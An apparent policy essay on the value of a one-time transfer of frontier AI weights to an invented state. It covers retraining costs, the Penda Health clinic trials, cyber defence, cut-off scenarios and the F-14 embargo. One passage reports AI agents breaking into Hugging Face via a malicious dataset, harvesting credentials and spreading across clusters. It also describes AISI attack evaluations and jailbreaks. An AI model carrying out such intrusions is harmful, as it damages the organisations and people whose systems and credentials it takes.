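Memory is the first obstacle. By a common rule, training all the weights of a model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to hold the planned changes and a running record of past ones as well as the weights. For the 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4, that is

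1.05 trillion × 16 bytes = 16.8 terabytes

or about 120 H200 chips, before any space for the text being processed. The cyber agency's 32 chips could run the model but not retrain all of it. They could probably manage a cheaper method, LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.

A state with 120 chips would find the computation itself quite manageable. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, 10 billion tokens of new laws, manuals and official documents would take

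6 × 52 billion × 10 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

A group of 120 H200s would finish in about 18 hours if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical speed at the two-byte precision usual in training. A trillion tokens, enough for a more thorough update, would take the same GPUs 75 days. Both figures are optimistic because real training runs fail and have to restart.

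The capability this adds is harder to estimate. The best-documented case close to Velmark's position is MBZUAI's first K2 Think model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025, *K2-Think*) started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model with no special training in reasoning, and first fine-tuned it on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and science. After this stage, the model correctly answered 79.3% of the questions from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 72.1% of those from 2025.

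They then used reinforcement learning. The model attempted about 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. This added only about 5% on the 2024 questions, compared with nearly 40% when they applied the same method directly to the original Qwen model, because the fine-tuning had already produced most of the available gain. Finally, they added a scaffold in which one model wrote a plan for each question, K2 Think produced three answers, and another model picked the best.

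Cheng and colleagues claim that the finished system matched or beat much larger models at competition mathematics. There is some reason for caution about these gains because the system is built on Qwen2.5. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced much of Qwen2.5's progress on a popular mathematics test to questions that had leaked into its training data, and the same training methods failed on newly written questions, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data*. The objection is weaker for the 2025 AIME because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before anyone sat that exam, though the questions could still have entered the data that MBZUAI used later.

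MBZUAI's team didn't need Alibaba's help for any of this, but it did rely on models built by others. The worked solutions came from a public dataset distilled from another model, AM-Thinking-v1, and the team used outside models to write the plans and judge the answers. If Velmark were cut off, it could still use open-weight models for these purposes, but if all of them were weaker than its transferred model, they would be less useful for improving it.

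The work also takes experienced people. The K2-Think paper has 31 authors and reports what went wrong. The team tried more than 30 sets of instructions and gained almost nothing. In another experiment, it limited the model's answers to 16,000 tokens at the start of reinforcement learning and later restored the limit to 32,000, which left the model worse than before the training began. A small government team could easily spend months on mistakes like that, and would need good private tests to notice them.

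In January 2026 MBZUAI released a second version, built on its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, instead of Qwen. It described the result as "fully sovereign" because it controlled the training from start to finish. Further training on K2-V2 raised its score on the Artificial Analysis index by 4 points. On one test its hallucination rate, a measure of how often it gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer, fell from 89% to 52%. Its score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. Additional training can therefore make fixed base weights considerably more useful for office work, even when the overall index rises only a little.

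The comparison between the two versions is less encouraging for a state with one old model. Before the extra reasoning training, K2-V2 already performed nearly as well as the first K2 Think, which had gone through all the stages above. Within about three months, MBZUAI had switched to a new base model that provided most of the gains from the earlier work. K2-V2 is more than twice as large as the Qwen model and had some fine-tuning of its own, so this isn't a clean comparison of old and new weights. Still, it suggests that Velmark should keep its training data, tests and tools in a form it can use on another model, because they may stay useful longer than the weights.

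### Which jobs need the supplier

With modifiable weights, only a better foundation has to come from another developer, and even that could be an open-weight model. Everything else takes staff, chips and current information. Sealed weights, which run only inside hardware that hides them from the recipient, change the answer for several jobs:

| Job | With modifiable weights | With sealed weights |
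|---|---|---|
| Adding recent facts by retrieval | Staff and current documents | The same |
| Repairing the serving software | Staff and the source code | The supplier, if the hardware accepts only approved software |
| Updating filters around the model | Staff and examples of new attacks | The same |
| Strengthening the model's own refusals | Staff, chips and training data | The supplier |
| Improving the scaffold | Staff and the supplier's documentation | The same, unless the system hides the model's reasoning |
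| Fine-tuning and continued training | Staff, chips and training data | The supplier |
| Obtaining a better foundation | The supplier, another developer or a free download | The same |

Sealing the weights prevents fine-tuning, which has to read and change them, but it doesn't prevent the use of retrieval, filters or scaffolds, which handle only the model's inputs and outputs. A supplier could build a training function into the sealed system, but it would then have to trust Velmark not to train the safeguards away. It is unclear how well any of this would work, since Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated encryption or hardware locks of this kind on a frontier model.

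A negotiator could most easily overlook the software row. A sealed system has to check which program is running before it decrypts the weights, or a recipient could load a program that copied them out. If only the supplier can approve new versions, then after a cut-off Velmark could not install a repair for its server, even if the repair was available to download. Velmark could ask in advance for the right to approve its own repairs, but the supplier would have good reason to refuse, because a program with access to the decrypted weights is the best place from which to steal them.

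## Which uses keep their value as a model ages

Suppose Velmark finds the chips and staff, maintains its serving software, and runs the transferred model for three years. Its clinics may get as much from the model in the third year as in the first. Its cyber agency probably won't, because foreign attackers will have newer models by then.

### Fixed standards and moving rivals

A use has a fixed standard if success depends only on the task. A tax letter that clearly states the right rate is good whatever models other countries have. A use is positional if its benefit depends on how the user's model compares with a rival's. A fund that trades shares with last year's model can lose money to a fund with this year's, even if its forecasts are as accurate as before.

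Let w again be the capability of the transferred model, R(t) the capability of the rival's model at time t, and b a function that turns capability into benefit. Then

fixed-standard benefit = b(w)

positional benefit = b(w − R(t))

The weights don't change, so b(w) stays the same. The positional benefit shrinks every time the rival gets a better model.

R(t) depends on who the rival is. A foreign intelligence service may have the best released model in the world, or a better unreleased one. A criminal gang that relies on free downloads has only the best open-weight model. Velmark stays ahead of that gang as long as its weights have exclusive value, and can then match it by downloading the same model. Leicht, however, expects attackers of every kind to get near-leading AI through open releases, stolen models and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

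In doubtful cases, a use is positional if Velmark's job would get harder when a stranger's model improved and Velmark's stayed the same.

This test works better on single tasks than on whole ministries, as the tax office shows. Leicht warns that AI-assisted filings and legal challenges could overwhelm a government with weak AI. Part of that problem is volume. If taxpayers file three times as many pages, Velmark needs about three times as many tokens, and so more chips, but an old model can still read them. Checking a filing against the law is also mostly a fixed-standard job, because whether a deduction is legal doesn't depend on who drafted the claim.

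Detecting disguised tax avoidance is a positional use, because an adviser with a newer model can design a scheme that Velmark's model is likely to miss. If the old model was once on general sale, the adviser may also have used it, and can revise the filing until a similar model no longer flags it. But a tax office, unlike a trading fund, can demand documents, compare a return with what banks and employers report, audit people at random, and ask parliament to close a loophole. None of this requires the newest model, so the office should fall behind more slowly than a fund would.

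### GPT-4o in Nairobi's clinics

The clearest field evidence on a fixed-standard use comes from Kenya, where Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship.

Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. Whenever an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the tool sends the model the record so far and a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour and the reasons for it, but the officer makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

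Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its officers access to the tool. The researchers then asked 108 physicians to review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them about the tool or the study. From 1 March, after a month for officers to get used to the system, those with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

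| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% | 13.9 |

The relative reduction and the number of visits per error avoided together imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. That is a worthwhile gain, but reviewers still found a treatment error in about half the visits where officers had the tool.

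Several features of the study make its results somewhat less convincing. OpenAI paid for it, employed several of its authors, and selected the reviewers, who read notes but saw no patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement in history-taking may be better record-keeping. Two physicians reviewing the same visit reached only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. Visits also took longer with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0).

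The study found no clear improvement in patients' recovery. About a week later, 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Around 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' own reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek treatment elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

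A later trial looked at patients' health more carefully. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The tool still used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports that it failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, not a significant difference. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, says the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

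The trial could have missed a modest benefit. With failure rates near 2% and about 4,800 patients in each group, chance alone can produce a difference of about half a percentage point. Preventing one treatment failure in six would have lowered the rate by only a third of a point. GPT-4o measurably improved the officers' decisions, but nobody has yet shown that it made their patients healthier.

### Whether a frozen model would keep helping

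GPT-4o led the ECI for about a month in 2024, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook it with a score of 130. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 167, at least 37 points above the original GPT-4o. But GPT-4o would still give the same useful warning to an officer who forgets to record a patient's temperature.

Medicine changes after a model is trained. Officers in the first study asked for current Kenyan guidelines and for advice that considered which drugs were available locally. Penda can supply much of this in the prompt, because it gives written instructions to a general model instead of fine-tuning one. A new disease, or a change in how doctors reason about an old one, would be harder to fit into a prompt.

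The benefit also depended on how Penda used the model. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, an estimate compatible with no effect. Officers often left red warnings unresolved, and the system was sometimes too slow to help. Penda made it faster, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told officers how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. Over the following weeks, the reduction in treatment errors was 12.7%. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but Penda achieved it without a better model.

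Penda even had a reason to avoid some more capable models, because it found that speed mattered more than the extra quality of a reasoning model. Advice is of little use once the officer has told the patient what to do next. Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle in health AI is now putting models into practice, and their results support this. Before it used any language model, Penda had introduced fixed decision trees for common conditions. Together with other improvements, these raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year.

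A frozen model might have fewer errors to catch over time. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had AI Consult, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. The officers with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes. They would presumably keep some of that skill if the model disappeared, though an eleven-week study can't show for how long.

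By keeping the old model, Velmark would forgo the help that a better one could give. In three of the safety incidents that Penda reviewed, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a drug that doctors should not give in early pregnancy. If newer models caught more such cases, Velmark's patients would be getting worse care than was possible, even though their care had not deteriorated. A health regulator might eventually raise its standard to require the better tool, and Velmark's old weights might then fail that standard even without competition from a rival.

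This is good news for anyone who already holds an old model, but it is a weak reason to negotiate for one. By July 2025, the free Qwen3-235B scored about 16 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A clinic can probably download weights at this level and keep them, though Penda would have to test such a model on its own cases because the ECI doesn't measure medical skill.

### When a supplier retires a model

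Penda used GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers, so it could not decide how long the model would remain available. Suppliers regularly retire old models, partly because the chips that run them could serve newer ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but said at the time that API access would not change.

A forced replacement can disrupt a system even if the new model is better. Penda spent months adjusting when AI Consult should interrupt an officer. An early version raised red alerts too often for gaps in the patient's history, and Penda corrected this by changing the examples in the prompt. A new model might respond to the same examples differently and start interrupting too often again. Penda has a good way to check for this, called shadow mode, in which the system records the model's warnings but doesn't show them to officers. But Penda still has to do that work whenever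 the supplier retires a model.

With weights on its own machines, Velmark could choose when to change models. If a taxpayer appealed a 2028 assessment in 2031, Velmark's tax office could run the same model on the same documents again. The office would also need to keep the old serving software and settings, because changes in either can alter the output. The old software would have many security flaws by then, so it would be best to run it on an offline machine.

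Velmark would get the same continuity from an open-weight model it had saved. The transferred model is worth keeping for this purpose mainly if Velmark has already tested it, or if no free model can do the job.

### Cyber defence with an older model

AISI's tests of simulated attacks show how fast a positional use can change. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps in the 32-step attack on a company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

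Imagine that Velmark received Opus 4.6 in February and used it to test the power grid's defences. By April, an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview might get through a network that had stopped Velmark's own tester halfway. The agency could easily take its model's failure as evidence that the grid was safe. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

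1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

That figure exaggerates the danger to a well-guarded network. AISI's simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and four failed attempts on a real network would give defenders many chances to detect the attack. The two test results also don't show that Mythos Preview was twice as capable as Opus 4.6, because one measures how far a model got on average and the other measures how often it finished.

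More importantly, the test measures only attack. A defender has to find weaknesses, repair them, notice intruders and remove them, and an older model may be much better at some of these tasks than at carrying out a whole intrusion. Because an attacker has to complete every step of a route, a defender can block the route at any step. If Opus 4.6 gets through the first 16 steps, Velmark learns 16 places where it could block that route. A real network usually has other routes, though, and a stronger model may find one that Opus 4.6 missed.

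Repairs made with a model's help also keep their value after the model loses its advantage. If Velmark's agency uses the weights intensively in the first few months, every flaw it fixes in the grid software stays fixed after attackers get better models. This was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to defenders before the public could use anything like it. The remaining flaws will increasingly be ones that only a newer model can find, and each software update adds new flaws, so a one-time transfer is better suited to an initial round of repairs than to ongoing monitoring.

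Older weights keep their value longer against attackers who use free models. AISI placed GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber work. By July it had matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but not in the simulated networks. Five months after delivery, Velmark would therefore have been level with such attackers or slightly ahead, but well behind anyone with Mythos Preview.

### The model that Hugging Face could run itself

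A defender may sometimes do better with an older model it controls than with a newer one it doesn't. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected login credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

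According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, list the credentials that the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the suppliers' safeguards, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The company says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no credentials or attack data left its systems.

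The company's first account did not name the models that had refused, but Fortune (2026) later reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work". The intruders were running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one not yet released. Hugging Face was therefore using a free model to investigate what some of the strongest closed models in the world had done.

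The older model could do this partly because reading a log is close to a fixed-standard task. The intruders had left decoys to mislead anyone reading the log, but they couldn't make the 17,000 events any harder to read afterward. The case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have kept the same agents out. The evidence also comes from Hugging Face's description of its own work, and nobody has published a comparison with what Opus or Fable would have found if they had cooperated.

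Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident happens, though it says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A copy of the weights might arrive without the refusals if they came from filters around the model. If they came from training, the copy would refuse Velmark's investigators too, and Velmark couldn't change that with sealed weights. Velmark should therefore ask for a version that will analyse real attacks, and try it on old attack logs as soon as it arrives.

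It could also download GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did. The incident is a strong argument for having weights on one's own machines, but GLM-5.2's weights were free.

### How much of the frontier a state needs

People who advise governments disagree about how many uses are positional. Leicht thinks competition will make most of them positional. He expects firms with weaker AI to lose business to foreign rivals, governments to struggle with what other people's AI produces, and security services to face attackers with better tools. His example for firms is high-frequency trading, where companies spend enormous sums to save microseconds. He thinks AI will spread this pressure to whole industries.

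This claim seems too strong for much of the economy. A hospital in Velmark doesn't lose patients because a hospital abroad has a better model, and a local builder competes mainly with other local builders. Exporters of software, design or financial services are more exposed. Leicht allows that not every future will require the best AI for every use. He argues only that the risk is high enough for a responsible government to secure access.

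*Capability club*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and treats guaranteed frontier access as necessary for the economic and strategic benefits of AI, including higher productivity and effective protection from cyberattacks. The Kenyan results count against the productivity claim, at least for public services, because coaching and a faster system got more out of a model that was already a year old. The claim about cyberattacks is easier to defend.

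Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, objects that dependence on US frontier models is oversold. Her objection fits work with a fixed standard, where a cheaper or older model may be enough. It also fits how some users choose models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers as choosing on practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. But her objection is much less convincing for a cyber agency facing a rival that has Mythos Preview, and a country can misjudge which of its uses need a frontier model.

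Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national plans have not settled which uses can rely on "good enough" AI and which require the frontier. The memo draws on a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, held five days after the June cut-off. It suggests that even a country that meets most of its goals with open models may want assured access to frontier AI for a few demanding purposes. The United States could offer that access in return for commitments on safety and security, if other countries trusted it to keep its word.

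In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht accepts that fast followers might be enough if the AI market develops in a certain way. But writing on the weekend that Fable 5 went down, he thinks the evidence increasingly favours the worst case, in which the frontier is decisive and American access is unreliable.

The uses that most need a frontier model are largely positional, so the weights quickly lose value for them. If an old model is good enough for a task, a free one often is too. A one-time transfer is therefore most useful for work with a fixed standard that the transferred model can do and the best free model cannot. Velmark might, for example, find and fix a difficult class of flaw in its grid software, or search for candidate drugs against a local disease. Its advantage would last only until a free model could do the same work, but it would keep the repaired code and the list of drugs. It should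 therefore plan such projects before the weights arrive and do the hardest ones first.

### The transfer in Carnegie's four scenarios

Which uses keep their value depends partly on the direction of AI progress. In an article for Carnegie, Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil set out four scenarios, which differ in how fast the frontier advances and in how far the leading models outperform free or inexpensive ones (the "frontier premium"). They call fast progress with a large gap Chokepoint World. The names of the other scenarios suggest that Transform or Die combines fast progress with a small gap, Tiered Access slow progress with a large gap, and Adopt for Advantage slow progress with a small one.

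The article gives no ECI figures for them. As an illustration, let fast progress be 20 points a year and slow progress 5, and let a large premium be 20 points and a small one 5. If Velmark receives the best model on its release day, and open models improve as fast as the frontier, then

time until free models catch up = premium ÷ speed

| Scenario | Speed (points a year) | Premium on delivery (points) | Free models catch up after | Frontier gap after three years (points) |
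|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | 20 | 20 | 1 year | 60 |
| Transform or Die | 20 | 5 | 3 months | 60 |
| Tiered Access | 5 | 20 | 4 years | 15 |
| Adopt for Advantage | 5 | 5 | 1 year | 15 |

In Chokepoint World, the weights start far ahead of any free model. They may stay ahead for longer than a year, because Winter-Levy and colleagues imagine that the leading companies prevent distillation and protect their methods, so that followers fall further behind. Velmark could use such a model for valuable fixed-standard work, but its cyber agency would still be 60 points behind the best attackers after three years. The United States would also be least willing to hand over weights under these conditions, since Winter-Levy and colleagues expect national security agencies to push for tighter limits as models become more dangerous.

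In the Transform or Die scenario, the transfer would add almost nothing. A free model would overtake the weights within three months, possibly before Velmark's engineers finished installing them. Chips and trained staff would help more, because Velmark could use them with each new open model. Of the four scenarios, this was the closest to conditions in May 2026, when the frontier was rising by about 15 points a year and open models were about 8 points behind.

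The transfer is worth most in Tiered Access. A 20-point lead over free models would take four years to disappear, and even positional uses would lose value slowly. If the supplier gave different countries different levels of hosted access, as the name implies, a copy at home would also protect Velmark if the supplier later lowered its level.

In Adopt for Advantage, the weights would give Velmark a small lead for a year, which would be worth having if delivery were cheap. Most of the gains would come from the kind of work Penda did after its disappointing first month, and Velmark could do that with a free model.

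Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the two variables are connected and that the world may move from one scenario to another. Velmark would gain from a widening gap only if its model was trained after the gap had opened, as with a halt to open releases.

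## What stored weights change when access is cut off

Kestria, an invented neighbour of Velmark, uses the same supplier's hosted model and owns the same number of chips. The only difference is that Velmark stores an earlier model's weights on its own machines. One evening the supplier ends hosted access for both countries.

From then on, Kestria has to rely on the best open-weight model, which scores O(T) on the date of the cut-off, T. Velmark can use that model or its stored weights, whichever is better. The capability saved by the stored weights is the difference between the two countries:

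max(w, O(T)) − O(T) = max(0, w − O(T)) = A(T)

This is the exclusive value of the weights on the date of the cut-off. It doesn't depend on the score of the lost hosted model, so losing a better service doesn't make a state's stored copy more valuable.

A treaty that sets a delivery date for the weights cannot also set when access will be cut off. Suppose open models catch up with the stored model four months after its release, and the cut-off is equally likely to come in any month of the three years after that release. The chance that the weights are still better than open models when Velmark needs them is then 4 in 36, or one in nine. If open models take six months to catch up, the chance is one in six.

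### Eighteen days, a year, and a year without open models

Suppose the cut-off comes early, when the weights still have some exclusive value. The stored model came out two months ago with a score of 150, then the best in the world. The frontier rises by 1.25 points a month, and open models lag it by four months. At the cut-off, the supplier's newest model scores 152.5, Velmark's copy 150 and the best free model 147.5. Kestria has to fall back on the free model and loses 5 points, while Velmark can use its copy and loses only 2.5.

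If access returns after 18 days, free models will have gained about 0.7 points, shrinking Velmark's advantage over Kestria from 2.5 points to 1.8. Both countries then go back to using frontier models.

In a year-long cut-off, a free model catches up with the stored weights after two months. For the other ten months, Velmark and Kestria may as well both run the same free model, which is 5 points behind the supplier's latest model.

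In the third case the cut-off also lasts a year, but nobody has published good weights. Each country's own model is small and scores 130, the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Velmark's stored copy keeps it 20 points ahead of Kestria all year, but the frontier rises from 152.5 to 167.5, so Velmark's gap to the frontier grows from 2.5 points to 17.5.

| Cut-off | Points saved on the first day | Points saved on the last day | Share of Kestria's total loss that Velmark avoids |
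|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 2.5 | 1.8 | 43% |
| One year | 2.5 | 0 | 4% |
| One year, no open models | 20 | 20 | 67% |

The last column adds up the points lost over the whole cut-off, so a small loss counts for more over a year than over two weeks.

With open models available, the stored weights bridge the whole interruption if

age of the weights at the cut-off + length of the cut-off < open-weight lag

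The first case passes easily, at 2.6 months against 4. In the second, the sum is 14 months, so the weights delay Velmark's full loss by only two months. Without open models, the answer depends on how Velmark uses the weights. Its tax office could keep drafting letters with its copy for years. Its cyber agency would be 17.5 points behind the best-equipped attackers after one year and 47.5 behind after three, so the weights would help it only temporarily.

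### What the score leaves out

In the 18-day case, the weights save about two points, which most of Velmark's staff would never notice. But the calculation assumes that Kestria switches to a free model on the first evening. Its engineers would first have to choose a model, load it, rewrite the prompts and test the results. If that takes six weeks, access returns before they finish, and Kestria has no model for all 18 days.

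Velmark avoids this only if it was already running the stored copy for some of its work. If its staff had used the newer hosted model for everything, they would have to adapt their prompts to the older one and would discover its weaknesses only during a crisis.

Nobody knows at the start how long a cut-off will last. Customers had spent 18 days not knowing whether to wait or move when Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access would begin to return on 1 July. Kestria has to decide on the first morning, and it wastes six weeks of work if it moves too soon. Velmark can run its most important work on the stored copy while it waits.

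It can also keep sensitive data at home while it looks for another supplier. Kestria might have to send its tax records to a second foreign company on whatever terms it can get in a hurry. Leicht points out that developers' standard offerings leave customers little room to negotiate over privileged data and little guarantee that they can move their work to another developer.

He distinguishes a cut-off from two milder risks. A supplier can keep raising prices, or it can ration access when it wants the chips for something else. Stored weights help against both, because Velmark can move routine letters to its own machines and buy less. That limits what the supplier can charge, but only for as much work as Velmark's chips can handle.

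Leicht suggests that allies keep a developer such as Mistral in business as a shared fallback in case of a full cut-off. Such a company would keep releasing better models during a year-long cut-off, while stored weights would stay the same. But the allies would have to support it in peacetime, and Leicht isn't sure that developers that trail the frontier can stay solvent.

An open-weight model installed and tested in advance would serve all of these purposes just as well, and Kestria could have prepared one without signing any agreement. During a short cut-off, Velmark's treaty adds a couple of points, plus any ability that the open-weight models lack.

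### Delivered weights and the hold-up problem

Once Velmark has usable files, the supplier has kept its promise and can no longer break it. This makes a one-time transfer unusually credible, but the files lose value every month. Next year's model would be worth more to Velmark, and the supplier can decline to deliver it.

Economists call this difficulty the hold-up problem. For example, a parts maker might build a factory to supply a single carmaker. No contract can settle every detail for the next ten years, so once the factory is built, the carmaker can demand a lower price because the parts maker has no other buyer. A parts maker that expects this may build a smaller factory, or none.

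For Velmark, the equivalent of the factory is whatever it gives up to join the agreement. Suppose it closes its national training programme and the researchers find jobs abroad. Suppose also that access to the supplier's newest model is worth $100 million a year to Velmark (all figures here are invented). The supplier can demand at most the difference between that and the value of Velmark's best alternative.

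| Velmark's position | Value of its best alternative | Most the supplier can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining, with its own programme | 70 | 30 |
| Programme closed, no stored weights | 40 | 60 |
| Programme closed, newly delivered weights | 55 | 45 |
| Programme closed, free models have caught up | 40 | 60 |

Closing the programme doubles what the supplier can demand. Fresh weights halve that increase until a free model is as good. The supplier's government might want a mining licence or a vote at the United Nations instead of money.

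Velmark can work this out before it signs. It may refuse to join, or join and quietly keep its researchers on the payroll, which would undermine an agreement meant to limit training. Contract terms can rule out some demands in advance if somebody can enforce them. Velmark could also give things up in stages, for example by pausing its programme for two years before closing it.

After delivery, the supplier still controls the next model, often the next shipment of chips, and, if the weights are sealed, the approved hardware. Chicago Policy Review argues that American leverage over allies will last only while the capability gap is large enough to make access valuable. A transfer closes most of that gap on the day of delivery. The gap then widens by 1.25 points a month as frontier models improve, even if the supplier does nothing hostile, and the supplier regains its leverage sooner if AI improves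 faster.

### What the supplier risks

A supplier of hosted access can cut off a member's access if it breaks the rules. With a one-time transfer, Velmark receives the whole benefit at the start, while its duties, such as admitting inspectors and limiting its own training runs, continue for years. It could take the weights, leave the agreement a month later and restart its training programme with a better AI assistant than it had before.

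Obsolescence makes it less tempting to leave once the weights are delivered. On the earlier figures, a recipient that leaves on delivery day takes a 5-point lead over free models that is gone in four months. But if the guarantee covers only existing weights, the recipient also loses little by leaving, because the supplier has promised no later model that it could withhold. The penalty for leaving then has to come from something else, such as the loss of hosted access, chips or trade. The supplier's ability to withhold successor models is therefore a danger to an honest recipient, but it also gives a doubtful one a reason to stay honest.

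The supplier also worries about misuse, since it can't punish a recipient by recalling the files. How much obsolescence reduces this risk depends on whether the harmful use requires keeping up with other people's models. An old model becomes less useful for breaking into foreign networks as their owners use newer models to repair flaws. But a government that uses its copy to sort citizens' private messages by political opinion can do that as well in 2029 as in 2026, because newer models elsewhere don't make the messages harder to read.

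Recalling Velmark's copy and deleting it would achieve very little once anyone can download a free model that sorts messages just as well. This doesn't hold for a dangerous ability that open-weight developers deliberately leave out of their models.

A recipient might also pass the weights to the supplier's main rival. Iran reportedly did something similar with its American F-14 fighters. *Soviets Get U.S. Fighters* in the Los Angeles Times relays a claim by a single contributor to Jane's Defence Weekly that Iran let the Soviet Union test them. Whether or not the claim is true, Washington had no direct way to prevent such a test once the aircraft were in Iran.

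### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran bought the F-14 Tomcat when it was one of the most advanced fighters in the world and Iran was a close American ally. Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* puts the price of 80 aircraft and 633 long-range Phoenix missiles at $2 billion. The United States delivered 79 of the aircraft, along with ten years' worth of spare parts and pilot training, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the 1979 revolution, the American technicians left and Washington embargoed the parts. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* reports that in 1981 Washington refused the manufacturer, Grumman, a licence to sell any parts to Iran.

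The CIA's May 1980 memorandum *Iran* forecast that few, if any, of the country's F-14s would be airworthy after that December, but the fleet kept flying for more than four decades.

The later counts come from four sources. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) relied on satellite images, and the agency's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) gave a broader assessment six months later. The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) cites a Flight Global survey, and The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* cites the aviation historian Tom Cooper for the final figure.

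| Date | F-14s in working order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| December 1983 | 14 to 20 | CIA |
| Mid-1984 | 10 to 15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 2019 | about 24 in service, perhaps not all airworthy | The National Interest |
| Early 2026 | about 10 | The Space Review |

The two figures for 1984 can't both be right. Smithsonian magazine's account draws on Iranian crews, who had their reputation to defend. The CIA assumed that aircraft in closed shelters were out of action if it saw no activity around them, so it may have counted too few working aircraft. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, quoted by Michigan Public, says that Iran kept 20 to 30 aircraft flying during its 1980–1988 war with Iraq. Even by the highest count, about half the fleet was out of use within five years of the revolution.

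To keep the rest flying, mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, and by 1984 they had nearly run out of parts to salvage. Iran paid inflated prices for electronics through indirect channels. About 120 foreign technicians did or supervised difficult maintenance across the air force. Parts for the F-14 were the hardest to find because only American companies made them. The crews blamed a shortage of qualified mechanics more than a lack of parts, and the satellite study lists both problems. Iran also fired almost all its Phoenix missiles and could not replace them.

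The F-14s' combat results are also disputed. Iran claimed that they shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, of which The Space Review lists 55 as confirmed. Crews recalled that one or two F-14s could make a whole Iraqi formation turn back. The CIA assessed in September 1984 that Iran's air force as a whole had never been a significant factor in the war. By 2026 the F-14s were out of date as well as scarce. Ward Carroll, who flew in them for the US Navy, said an F-14 "would have no chance" against an F-35.

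The United States also had to enforce the embargo for decades. Prosecutors pursued parts smugglers from the 1980s onwards. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them cut up rather than stored, so that no parts could reach Iran.

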